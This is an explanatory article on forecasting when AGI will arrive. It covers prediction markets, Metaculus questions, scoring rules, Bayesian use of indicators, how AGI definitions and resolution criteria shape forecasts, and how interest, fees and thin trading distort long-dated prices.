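# Forecasting the arrival of AGI with prediction markets, conditional forecasts and indicators

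## How markets, forecasting platforms and indicators work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Governments, companies and researchers have plans that depend on when it will arrive, and whether it will, so they try to forecast it. Some read the prices of contracts that pay out if AGI arrives by a certain year. Others ask how likely AGI is if some nearer event happens first, or track quantities such as the revenue of AI companies and the amount of computation used to train models. Each forecasting question uses its own definition of AGI, and the choice of definition can change the forecast by years or decades.

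### A contract that pays one dollar

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if AGI arrives by a given date. A trader who thinks the probability is 30% expects a payout of 30 cents, so buying the contract for 25 cents gives an expected profit of 5 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the trader should instead buy the contract that pays one dollar if AGI does not arrive by that date, which costs 60 cents and has an expected payout of 70 cents.

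In *CS269I*, a set of lecture notes on incentives in computer science, Roughgarden uses this rule to explain why observers usually read the price as the market's estimate of the probability. People buy when the price is below their own probability and sell when it is above. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so it settles somewhere among the traders' probabilities.

On Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, traders set the price rather than a bookmaker. For example, if one trader offers 60 cents for a Yes share and another offers 40 cents for a No share, the offers add up to a dollar, so Polymarket matches them and turns the dollar into one share of each kind. The winning share later pays the dollar. The displayed percentage is the midpoint between the best offer to buy Yes and the best offer to sell it, unless the two are more than ten cents apart, in which case the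 site shows the last traded price.

In one example from 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* let people bet on the value of the AI company Anthropic when it first sells shares to the public. For the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, a Yes share cost 68.3 cents and a No share 37.3 cents, so buying both meant paying 105.6 cents for a guaranteed dollar. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and Polymarket displayed the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3, which is 65.5%. That figure therefore had a margin of almost three points on either side, in addition to any error in the traders' judgment.

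Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* argues that a prediction market should be at least as good as the best expert over the long run, because otherwise anyone could get rich by betting on whatever the expert thinks. The argument works well for bets on elections and sports, which repeat and pay out soon. It is weaker for AGI, where there is only one event to bet on and the payout may be many years off.

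Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, treat a market's price as a probability by assuming that traders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payout. They think this is reasonable when the sums are small, but warn that prices can differ from probabilities if the event itself changes how much people value an extra dollar. In the same year, Charles Manski objected that little theory supported reading prices as probabilities. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* with a broad class of models in which the price is usually close to the average of the traders' beliefs. This result is reassuring for ordinary questions but less so for AGI, which might change everyone's income and therefore how much they value an extra dollar. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* also points out that traders cannot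 be rewarded for correctly forecasting an outcome that prevents the payout, such as human extinction.

### Real money, play money and no money

People bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, describes Kalshi as a regulated betting exchange. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $2.7 billion of trading on the two platforms on the 2026 US elections and $8.5 billion on those of 2024. By comparison, the market on Anthropic's valuation had drawn about $319,000.

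Manifold works in much the same way but with a play currency called mana. New users get 1,000 mana free and cannot turn any of it into cash. Anyone can open a market on any question, and its creator normally decides the outcome, although moderators can overrule them. Manifold maintains that play money is enough because traders compete for prestige, and it publishes its track record so that others can check. Its main advantage for AGI forecasting is that anyone who wants a price on an unusual or distant question about AI can create a market for it.

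Metaculus is a forecasting platform, a site that collects probability forecasts and scores them once the answer is known. It asks each user directly for a probability, or for a spread of probabilities over possible dates, and combines the answers into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market, since its users buy no shares and stake no money, but news reports often call the result a market forecast.

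Suppose three people put the probability of AGI by some date at 10%, 30% and 80%. If they forecast at the same time on a platform that reports the median, it shows 30%, even if the most confident of them goes up to 99%. In a market, that person could buy more shares and push the price up. This is useful if they have good information, but harmful if they merely have a lot of money.

All these sites need resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when a question counts as answered. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. A forecast of AGI on these sites is a forecast that the question's criteria will be met, so someone who quotes the number without reading the criteria may misstate what was forecast.

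### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. If five out of ten questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who answered 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts give no indication of which five were more likely.

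The Brier score catches the difference. For a single question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. The forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Now take a second forecaster, who answered 80% on five of the questions, of which four came true, and 20% on the other five, of which one came true. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated too. Eight of the forecasts were off by 0.2 and cost 0.04 each, and two were off by 0.8 and cost 0.64 each. The total is 1.60 and the average 0.16, clearly better than 0.25.

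The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes 30% and says 30% expects a score of 0.21 on that question. Saying 20% instead worsens the expected score to 0.22, and saying 50% worsens it to 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus uses another proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The log score penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. A person who said 99% and was wrong gets −4.6, and one who said 99.9% and was wrong gets −6.9.

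Scores from different sets of questions are not very comparable, because some questions are harder to forecast. Metaculus noted in an analysis of its own AI forecasts that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a Brier score worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability is between 30% and 70%.

A more basic difficulty with AGI is that a single outcome can't show whether a forecast was sensible. A 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 if AGI arrives by the date and 0.09 if it doesn't, but neither score shows whether 30% was a reasonable estimate. Calibration can only be judged over many questions, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Trust in a Metaculus or Polymarket figure for AGI therefore has to be based on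 how the same crowd did on other questions, most of them nearer-term and easier to settle.

### Why people watch indicators

The target is the event a forecaster wants to know about. An indicator, or proxy, is a measurable quantity or a nearer event that people watch because they think it is informative about the target. The practice is much older than AI forecasting. Before the Iraq war of 2003, traders could buy a contract that paid if Saddam Hussein lost power by the end of June. Wolfers and Zitzewitz plotted its price beside the price of oil and a journalist's running estimate of the chance of war. The three moved together, so someone without access to the contract could have learned a good deal about Hussein's chances of losing power from the oil price.

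The case for indicators is even stronger with AGI. People will see it arrive once at most, and by then they will have made the decisions that depended on the date: what safety research to fund, what laws to pass, how many power stations to build. Indicators are available now, and many change every few months. One is an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster who expected it to double every two years would have found out within a year or so that something was wrong.

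People can also use indicators to decide in advance how they will respond. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments write down triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, or AI that carries out more than half of AI research. An official can check either trigger without first defining general intelligence.

An indicator helps forecast the arrival of AGI only if the two are connected, and much impressive AI news is connected to it only loosely. The next step is to quantify the connection.

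### How far an indicator should move a forecast

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 30% probability to AGI arriving by a certain date and a 20% probability to an indicator event, such as a revenue figure or a test result. The forecaster would put AGI by that date at 60% if the indicator event happens and at 22.5% if it does not. These figures are easiest to follow as 100 equally likely imaginary futures.

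| | AGI by the date | No AGI by the date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Event does not happen | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The rows give the forecaster's conditional probabilities of AGI, which are 60% if the event happens (12 of 20 futures) and 22.5% if it doesn't (18 of 80). The columns give the probability of the event, which is 40% in futures with AGI (12 of 30) and 11.4% in futures without it (8 of 70). People often confuse the probability of AGI given the event with the probability of the event given AGI. Both count the same 12 futures, but the first is their share of the 20 futures with the event, and the second is their share of the 30 with AGI.

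The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the target event will happen than if it will not. Here it is 40% divided by 11.4%, or 3.5. To apply it, the forecaster turns the probability into odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 30% is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

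which gives 0.43 × 3.5 = 1.5. Odds of 1.5 are 3 to 2, a probability of 60%, as in the table. This is Bayes' rule in its handiest form.

The forecast also changes if the event doesn't happen. The probability of that is 60% in futures with AGI and 88.6% in futures without, a ratio of 0.68, so the forecast falls from 30% to 22.5%. The fall is smaller than the rise would have been because the forecaster already expected the event not to happen. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible forecasts average to the original 30% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 22.5% = 30%). A forecaster who is sure that next year's news will raise the estimate should therefore have raised it already.

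How much an event should change a forecast depends on the ratio between its probability if AGI is near and its probability if AGI is not, and has little to do with how striking the event looks. If a new model has a 95% chance of breaking some record when AGI is near and a 90% chance when it is not, the ratio is 1.06, and seeing the record fall should raise a forecast of 30% to about 31%. An event can be a useful indicator without causing AGI, just as the oil price could be an indicator of Saddam Hussein's fall without causing it.

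Estimating the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. A doctor can find out how often a test comes back positive in people with a disease, because many people have had the disease. AGI has never arrived, so nobody can count how often a given indicator came before it, and the 40% and the 11.4% have to come from somebody's judgement or from a market. Bayes' rule can keep these estimates consistent with one another even when they are wrong.

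### Other ways of forecasting AGI

Forecasters also use two methods older than markets and indicators: expert surveys and compute models. In expert surveys, AI researchers estimate when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Compute models estimate how much computation a human-level system would need, often by comparison with the brain, and project when developers will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known, gave a median of around 2050, and later versions with newer trend data give dates around 2030. The Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, for a question that sets a lower bar for AGI than many common definitions.

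Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates means more because it appears across independent methods, but the methods are only partly independent. A Metaculus forecaster may well start from a compute model, check the result against a survey and then adjust it when the latest time horizon estimate comes out. A researcher filling in a survey has probably seen the Metaculus forecast. When forecasts from different methods all move earlier in the same year, part of the agreement comes from people reading the same charts and each other's forecasts.

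## Defining AGI so that a question can be resolved

In a 2023 survey reported by Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Employers would need some time to put the machines to work, but jobs consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why that would take 69 years. Different wordings of a single definition can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, since people in the same organization who look at the same data still reach very different dates.

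A forecasting question needs a definition that somebody can check. The main Metaculus questions use lists of tests, Manifold's yearly markets rely on a person's judgement, and Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet on whether a company will announce AGI.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus users wrote the site's two main AGI questions. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has easier criteria than Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Each question has four criteria, and a single system has to meet all of them.

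| | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% on average on the MMLU exam, and at least 75% in every subject |
| Math or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT math section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on the APPS programming problems, with one attempt at each |
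| Game or robotics | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a model kit of a Ferrari 312 T4 |

In a Turing test, judges chat with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. The test is adversarial if the judges do their best to identify the machine. Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects.

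According to Metaculus (2023), a typical college-educated person could easily do everything on the weak list. Only some people need to be able to do what is on the general list. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the general question's rules, can be resolved by a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a committee vote if people disagree. A company could therefore settle the question without a public test.

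A system could meet the general criteria without being AGI in the ordinary sense. None of them tests whether it can work on its own for weeks, learn a new job or have an original scientific idea. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that its creator would not be comfortable calling the winning system AGI, although only seven people had traded on it.

The question could also stay open long after AI can do any office job, because the system still has to build the model car. The Turing test is another obstacle, because developers train their models to be honest and to refuse certain requests. A judge might identify even a very capable model as an AI just by asking for something that its terms of service forbid. The model would also have to hide how much it knows. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* quotes Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the contest's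 bronze medal in 2018, as saying that someone who can give the exact population of Norway does not seem very human.

### Why the weak question is still open

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor, counted three of the four weak criteria as met, leaving only the Atari game. According to the summary of his post in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test.

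This count is generous because it combines three models and the question requires one, though newer models can presumably do what GPT-3 and GPT-4 did. The SAT criterion also requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, and data drawn from much of the public internet almost certainly includes more.

The evidence on the Turing test is weaker still. In the Loebner finals, each of four judges had 25 minutes to question a chatbot and a person, and the chatbot had to fool half the judges to win silver. GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time in a 2025 experiment, but traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* pointed out that those conversations lasted five minutes and that the judges were not experts. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so nobody can settle the matter by entering it. Metaculus' separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*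 (2021), was resolved as "ambiguous".

AI companies have little reason to build a system that can explore *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play, because it wouldn't win them customers the way better programming does. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes and was also still open in late 2025.

Because one system must meet all the criteria, the question cannot resolve before the slowest of them. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which AI first meets each criterion, the resolution date T satisfies

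T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

and the probability of a yes by any given date is at most the lowest of the four separate probabilities. Suppose AI has already met three criteria and has a 40% chance of meeting the fourth by the end of 2027. The whole question then has at most a 40% chance, however good the models become at math. If two criteria remain, each with a 50% chance, the limit is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always arrive together. The median for the full list can therefore be later than the median for any item on it.

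The forecasts fit this pattern, as the expected date slipped by almost two years while models improved a great deal. When a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median for the weak question was 18 October 2025. By the end of October 2025, it was 17 October 2027. A list that Metaculus published between May and October 2026 gives a median of 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

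Robotics probably has a similar effect on the general question. In October 2025 that question's median was in 2033, while the median in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029. The comparison is rough because the groups of forecasters differed, but it suggests that people expected AI to pass a very hard Turing test several years before it met the general question's other requirements.

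### How the general median has moved

In 2020, the median forecast for the general AI question was about 50 years away, and it has since moved in both directions. One of the figures below comes from Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which preserves a copy of the question from March 2026.

| Date of the forecast | Median | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
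| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | 8.0 | Barnett |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| Between May and October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4.0 to 4.5 | Metaculus |
| After 10 November 2026 | 15 April 2030 | 3.4 | Metaculus |

The latest median is just 11 days later than the one from February 2025, but 21 months had passed between the two forecasts, so the expected wait had fallen by a third. The middle half of the forecast covered about 11 years in February 2025, almost 17 at the end of October 2025 (October 2028 to June 2045), and under 9 in the 2026 list (March 2028 to October 2036).

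It is hard to tell how much of this came from people changing their minds, because the number of forecasters grew from 1,499 to about 1,900 and the newcomers may have had different views. News about robots alone could also move the median. A forecaster who expects AI to do all office work by 2028, but doubts that a robot will build the model car before 2032, should answer 2032.

### Markets that depend on a judge

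Manifold's yearly AGI markets have no list of tests. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* resolves YES if someone creates and announces a system that can perform any intellectual task a person can, which includes the ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience". A user called RemNi wrote matching markets for years into the 2040s and then deleted the account, so traders had to work out who would resolve the markets and how.

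A moderator suggested using the Turing test from *AGI When?*, the market behind the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page. Some traders replied that an AI could pass such a test without being able to learn from experience. Others thought that judges who knew the usual weaknesses of language models would catch even a real AGI. Several preferred the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do whatever a person hired to work from a computer can do. One trader wanted to cancel the markets and start again, but others objected that this would wipe out profits people had already made. The moderator was betting on No and told the other traders about this bias.

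A lenient judge could resolve such a market to yes without AGI, for example by accepting a model that takes extensive notes as one that learns from experience. A strict judge could keep it open for years after most people thought AGI had arrived. So the price is partly a forecast of what the judge will accept. Leaving the decision to experts does not remove this problem. The Manifold market on weak AGI relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that such experts are biased.

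### Waiting for an announcement

Kalshi has a much simpler rule for its market on OpenAI. The contract pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where users of a crypto wallet can trade the contract. In April 2026, prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

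Forecasts from such markets have been too high at least once. In early 2025, Polymarket gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year, and Kalshi gave 24%, but OpenAI made no such announcement. For the following year, the two sites gave 11% to 15%, according to The Information.

Kalshi also has a contract on whether any company will achieve AGI, which Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists at 64% before 2029 and 71% before 2030. The company has to state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-level" do not count. Any startup that at least two of the listed news organizations have covered could trigger a payout with a press release. This may be why the price is higher than the forecast on Metaculus, where users give less than a 50% chance that the general question's criteria will be met by the same date.

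An announcement could be marketing, and a company that had AGI might keep it secret, call it "superintelligence" or avoid the term for legal reasons. A forecaster can allow for both possibilities. Suppose the chance of AGI before 2030 is 50% if OpenAI makes an announcement by then and 20% if it doesn't. With a 44% chance of an announcement, the probability of AGI before 2030 is 0.44 × 50% + 0.56 × 20%, or about 33%. The 50% and 20% are invented, and readers can substitute their own estimates.

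### A definition in dollars

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That was too vague for its partnership with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) describes how the companies tried to deal with this. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

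The target was far off. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

Accountants can check profits, but profits measure how well a business does, not how capable its AI is. A company could make $100 billion from a popular product that is far from AGI, while an AGI might earn little for years if it were expensive to run or if competitors offered something similar for less. The reported wording also required only the ability to generate the profits, which is much harder to audit than actual profits.

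Each company also had a reason to favor a particular answer. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a Verge article from October 2025, explains that OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by slowing the process down. That month, OpenAI announced that the two companies had agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration. The arrangement ended six months later, in April 2026. Under the new terms, described in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license through 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

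### Precise criteria or a judge

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere writes that question writers can either leave the concept loose and accept that forecasters will have slightly different things in mind, or work hard to define it exactly. Sempere likes neither option much, but thinks forecasting works best with clear definitions.

Precise criteria let strangers bet against each other without trusting anyone's judgment, and they ensure that forecasts made years apart refer to the same thing. But the people who write them have to guess which tasks will require general intelligence. In 2020, a good score on SAT math seemed like a reasonable sign of it. A judge can take account of what people have learned since, and can reject a system that qualifies on a technicality. One Manifold trader argued that the three sentences in RemNi's market captured AGI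 better than pages of Metaculus criteria. But judges can leave, hold bets of their own or change their minds, and the more money is at stake, the harder people will fight over the decision. Questions that resolve on company announcements avoid most of these disputes, but they measure what companies choose to say.

Precise questions are more useful for estimating a date because readers can see their faults and correct for them. A reader who thinks the robotics task adds three years to the forecast can subtract three years. Readers can't make a similar correction when the outcome depends on a judge who hasn't yet explained what would count as AGI.

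It also helps to ask several overlapping questions and combine them into an index, an approach that Sempere credits to the think tank CSET. A badly chosen criterion then affects only part of the result. The drawbacks are the extra work and the boredom of forecasting many near-identical questions.

### A checklist for AGI questions

Before writing a question about AGI, or relying on someone else's, it is worth checking the following:

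- Does the date refer to when the system exists, when someone demonstrates it or when a company announces it? These could be years apart.
- Does one system have to meet every criterion? If so, forecast the slowest criterion separately and compare it with the forecast for the whole list.
- Does anyone still run the required tests, and who would pay to run them on a new model?
- Is a developer's word enough, and does the developer gain from a particular answer?
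- Who settles disputes, may they bet on the question, and who takes over if they leave?
- What happens if the evidence is unclear? Traders should know beforehand whether they would get their money back.
- What is the most limited system that would count, and the most capable one that would not? If either seems likely to appear, the forecast needs adjusting before anyone uses it as a forecast of AGI.

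## Turning market prices into a probability for each year

The price of a contract on AGI "before 2029" is the probability that AGI arrives at any time up to then, not the probability that it arrives in 2028. To get a figure for each year, a forecaster needs several markets with the same rules and different deadlines. Their prices form a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that AGI has arrived by each date. If F(X) is the price of "before year X", the probability that AGI arrives during year X is

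F(X + 1) − F(X)

### From deadlines to years

RemNi's markets on Manifold form such a series. In February 2025, traders gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. In April and May 2026, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* stood at 3%, *Will we get AGI before 2028?* at 15% and *Will we get AGI before 2029?* at 29%. Subtracting each price from the next gives the following probabilities.

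| AGI arrives | Prices of February 2025 | Prices of April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In 2025 | 14% | Did not happen |
| In 2026 or 2027 | 33% | 15% (3% in 2026, 12% in 2027) |
| In 2028 | 10% | 14% |
| In 2029 or later, or never | 43% | 71% |

The first deadline, the end of 2025, passed without AGI. Manifold's price for "before 2026" had fallen to 1.1% by November 2025. If that market had resolved yes, the "before 2027" market would have too, but it was still open at 3% in May 2026.

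The other prices should have fallen somewhat because a year had passed. Removing 2025 from the February 2025 distribution leaves 86%, of which 33 points belong to 2026 and 2027. If traders had learned only that AGI did not arrive in 2025, the price for "before 2028" should have dropped from 47% to 33/86, or 38%, and "before 2029" from 57% to 50%. The actual prices of 15% and 29% show that traders also became more doubtful about the years still to come. Even so, the probability for 2028 alone rose, which the "before 2029" price does not show.

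Traders on the 2027 market disagreed about why its price had fallen. One thought that excitement had peaked when OpenAI announced its o3 model and had faded once people used the models that followed, but then noticed that the price had started falling before o3 came out. Another suggested that traders had realized the market's creator was gone and that moderators would judge the outcome more strictly, which would mean that part of the drop had nothing to do with AI.

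The median is the deadline at which the price reaches 50%. In late 2025, The Information reported that Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036.

A forecaster can also turn a platform's median and range into yearly probabilities. The 2026 forecast for the general AI question on Metaculus gives a 25% chance by 26 March 2028, 50% by 8 November 2030 and 75% by October 2036. The probability therefore rises by about 9.5 percentage points a year between the first two dates and about 4 a year from then until October 2036. A straight line between the first two dates gives 32% before 2029, close to Manifold's 29%, although the two questions define AGI differently.

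The prices that Solflare showed in April 2026 for Kalshi's contract about an announcement by OpenAI imply probabilities of 15% for the rest of 2026, 11% for 2027, and 18% for 2028 and 2029 together. No contract ended between those last two years, so the prices don't show how traders would have divided the 18%. The prices soon went out of date. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Anyone using the April prices after that would need to check how the market reacted.

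### Prices in the wrong order

If AGI arrives before 2028, it has also arrived before 2029. The price for the later deadline must therefore never be below the price for the earlier one, provided both contracts have the same rules.

Suppose Yes costs 20 cents for "before 2028" and 15 cents for "before 2029". A trader can buy No on the first for 80 cents and Yes on the second for 15 cents, for a total of 95 cents. If AGI arrives before 2028, the Yes share pays a dollar. If it has not arrived by the end of 2028, the No share pays a dollar. If it arrives during 2028, both pay. The trader makes at least 5 cents in every case, so people who notice this will trade until "before 2029" costs at least as much as "before 2028".

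Traders may not bother to correct a small mistake. Five cents on 95 is a return of 5.3%, which a savings account paying 4% a year earns in about 16 months. If the earlier deadline is further away than that, only a trader who hopes for the double payout has a reason to correct the prices.

Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* is one market that makes the order easy to see. It lists all the years on one page and resolves yes for every year after AGI's release. It defines AGI as a score above 95% across ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

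### Money tied up for years

In a bet that ends next week, traders can buy Yes when the price is below their own probability and No when it is above. If the bet ends in four years, they also have to consider what else they could do with the money.

Suppose someone believes that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving within four years and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. To them, a dollar paid in four years is worth $1/1.04⁴, or 85 cents, today. A Yes share has an expected payout of 40 cents, worth 34 cents today, and a No share has an expected payout of 60 cents, worth 51 cents today. No costs less than 51 cents only when Yes costs more than 49, so at any Yes price between 34 and 49 cents, this person does better by investing elsewhere than by buying either share.

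For a belief p, an interest rate r and a wait of n years, the general rule is:

- buy Yes if its price is below p / (1 + r)ⁿ
- buy No if the price of Yes is above 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)ⁿ

The gap between the two limits is 1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ, whatever the trader believes. When r is 4%, the gap is about 4 cents for a wait of one year, 15 cents for four years and 32 cents for ten. The calculation slightly undervalues Yes, because Yes pays as soon as AGI arrives, while No pays only at the deadline. If the trader thinks that AGI, should it arrive within the four years, would take two years on average, Yes is worth buying at up to 37 cents.

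Long-dated prices can therefore stay too high even when everyone agrees that they are. Someone certain that AGI will not arrive within four years still gains nothing by buying No unless Yes costs more than about 14.5 cents. A 14% price on a distant deadline may just mean that nobody finds betting against it worthwhile. This does not explain the 15% that Kalshi traders gave to an announcement before 2027, because with about eight months to go that threshold was under 3 cents.

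Yearly probabilities are less reliable than the prices themselves because they combine the errors of two prices. If money on Kalshi earned nothing while it was tied up, the April 2026 price of 26 cents for "before 2028" would have been compatible with any belief from 21% to 28%, and the price of 44 cents for "before 2030" with any belief from 35% to 51%. Subtracting one price from the other gives 18% for 2028 and 2029 combined, but the traders' real figure could have been anywhere from 7% to 30%.

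Play-money markets have the same problem, because mana tied up until 2030 can't be bet on a market that pays out next month. A skilled Manifold trader might grow a balance much faster than 4% a year on short-term bets, and so have even less reason to bet on long-term markets.

### What a dollar is worth after AGI

A Yes share on AGI pays out only if AGI arrives, and money may then be worth more or less to the share's owner than it is now. AI might make most goods so cheap that an extra dollar hardly matters. Governments might change who owns what, or the exchange might no longer exist.

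Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving, and a dollar will be worth half as much to them if it does. A Yes share, which pays a dollar if AGI arrives, is then worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 cents. A dollar kept in cash is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1, or 80 cents. The trader should therefore pay up to 20/80 of a dollar, or 25 cents, for the share. If every trader reasoned this way, the market would show 25% although they all believed 40%.

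In general, if v is the value of a dollar with AGI relative to its value without, then

price odds = belief odds × v

A reader who guesses v can recover the belief by dividing the odds implied by the price by v. At v = ½, a price of 44% implies a belief of 61%. The correction can also go in the opposite direction. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI might need a dollar twice as much afterwards, and could use the contract as insurance. With v = 2, a 40% belief supports a price of 57 cents. It is hard to know which group has more money in the market, so this effect makes the probability inferred from a price less certain, and we can't tell which way to adjust it.

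Human extinction needs separate treatment because it prevents any payout. Traders can ignore futures in which they die, since they would lose their savings there whether or not they had bet. If the 40% chance of AGI consists of 30 points in which people survive and 10 in which they don't, the price should be 30/(30 + 60), or 33 cents. One trader on the 2027 Manifold market called an all-No portfolio the only reasonable bet, arguing that AGI would quickly become superhuman and kill everyone, leaving "no point having mana". People who expect AGI to be both early and fatal have little reason to buy Yes, so the price largely omits their opinion.

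The effects of the waiting time and the falling value of money can add up. With v = ½, a four-year wait and 4% interest, a trader who thinks the probability is 40% buys Yes below 21 cents and No when Yes is above 36 cents. So the price can settle anywhere from 21 to 36 cents, a range entirely below the trader's 40% estimate.

### Few traders, fees and manipulation

Kalshi handled about $142 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). Almost half of that was parlays, which pay only if several bets all come true. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's at an earlier date. Bets on AI can attract substantial money if they end soon. The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets in one week on which model OpenAI would release.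 But Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 at one point had only $5,000 to $8,000 of liquidity (money available to trade against).

Trading volume in the Manifold series falls as the deadlines get later. Traders had bet about 230,000 mana on "before 2027", 150,000 on "before 2028" and 94,000 on "before 2029". In markets of this size, one person with a strong opinion can move the price by several points, which also changes the yearly probabilities.

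Fees further weaken the incentive to correct prices. If the trader who puts the probability at 40% and faces a four-year wait had to pay 2 cents per share, the range of prices at which they have no reason to trade would widen from 34–49 cents to 32–51 cents.

The usual protection against manipulation is weak for distant deadlines. Anyone who pushes a price away from the truth gives money to the traders who push it back, but those traders may have to wait years to collect it. Suppose a company wants a headline about a high chance of AGI and pushes the price of Yes from 35 to 48 cents. Traders who believe the chance is 40% and have four years to wait would lose by opposing it, because No becomes worth buying only when Yes reaches 49 cents. The company's money is tied up too, but it might consider that a cheap way to advertise.

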